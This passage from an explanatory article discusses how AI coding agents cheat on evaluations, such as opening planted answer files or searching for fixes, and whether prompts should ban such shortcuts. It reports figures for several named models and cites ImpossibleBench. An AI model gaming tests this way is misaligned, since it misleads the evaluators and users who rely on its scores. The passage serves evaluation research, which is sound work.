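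Instructions unrelated to cheating can make it more common. Two examples from earlier are the advice to consult the repository's history and the instruction in Jain's runs to keep working without stopping. Telling an agent to keep working is a typical elicitation technique, meant to stop it from giving up early. An agent that runs out of honest ideas but may not stop has more reason to look for the answer elsewhere. An evaluator who adds such instructions should check the logs for cheating again, even if an older version of the prompt produced none.

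### Should the instructions forbid cheating?

Adams and colleagues argue for banning web searches for the fix because a ban makes the rules explicit. Without one, an agent can reasonably search for the fix, since programmers do the same. Once the instructions forbid it, the evaluator can fairly penalize an agent that does it.

The argument against a ban is that it can hide a tendency worth measuring. People who use coding agents at work do not list every shortcut they would object to, and often do not know which ones exist. Claude Opus 5 opened the planted files in 31 percent of runs with no added instruction and in none when the prompt banned the folder by name. An evaluator who tested only with that ban would have concluded that the model does not take such shortcuts.

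Which view is right depends on what the evaluation is for. If it is meant to measure programming ability, the instructions should ban cheating, because the ban adds only one sentence and the score is not supposed to measure a tendency to cheat. The technical barriers should stay in place, though, because a ban works much better on some models than on others. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and an open network, a vague ban might achieve nothing, and the score would then reflect obedience as well as ability.

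If the purpose is to measure the tendency itself, the evaluator should run the tasks both with and without a ban. Runs without a ban are closer to ordinary use, but their results mix dishonesty with reasonable misunderstanding. Violating a clear ban is much stronger evidence of misconduct. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic condition, since a real evaluator can tell an agent not to cheat but cannot name a weakness nobody has discovered yet.

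A single test of this kind is not enough to judge a model's honesty in general. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on *ImpossibleBench*, where the only way to pass is to satisfy tests that contradict the task. Of the four, GLM-5.2 had opened the planted files most often but cheated least often on the impossible tasks.
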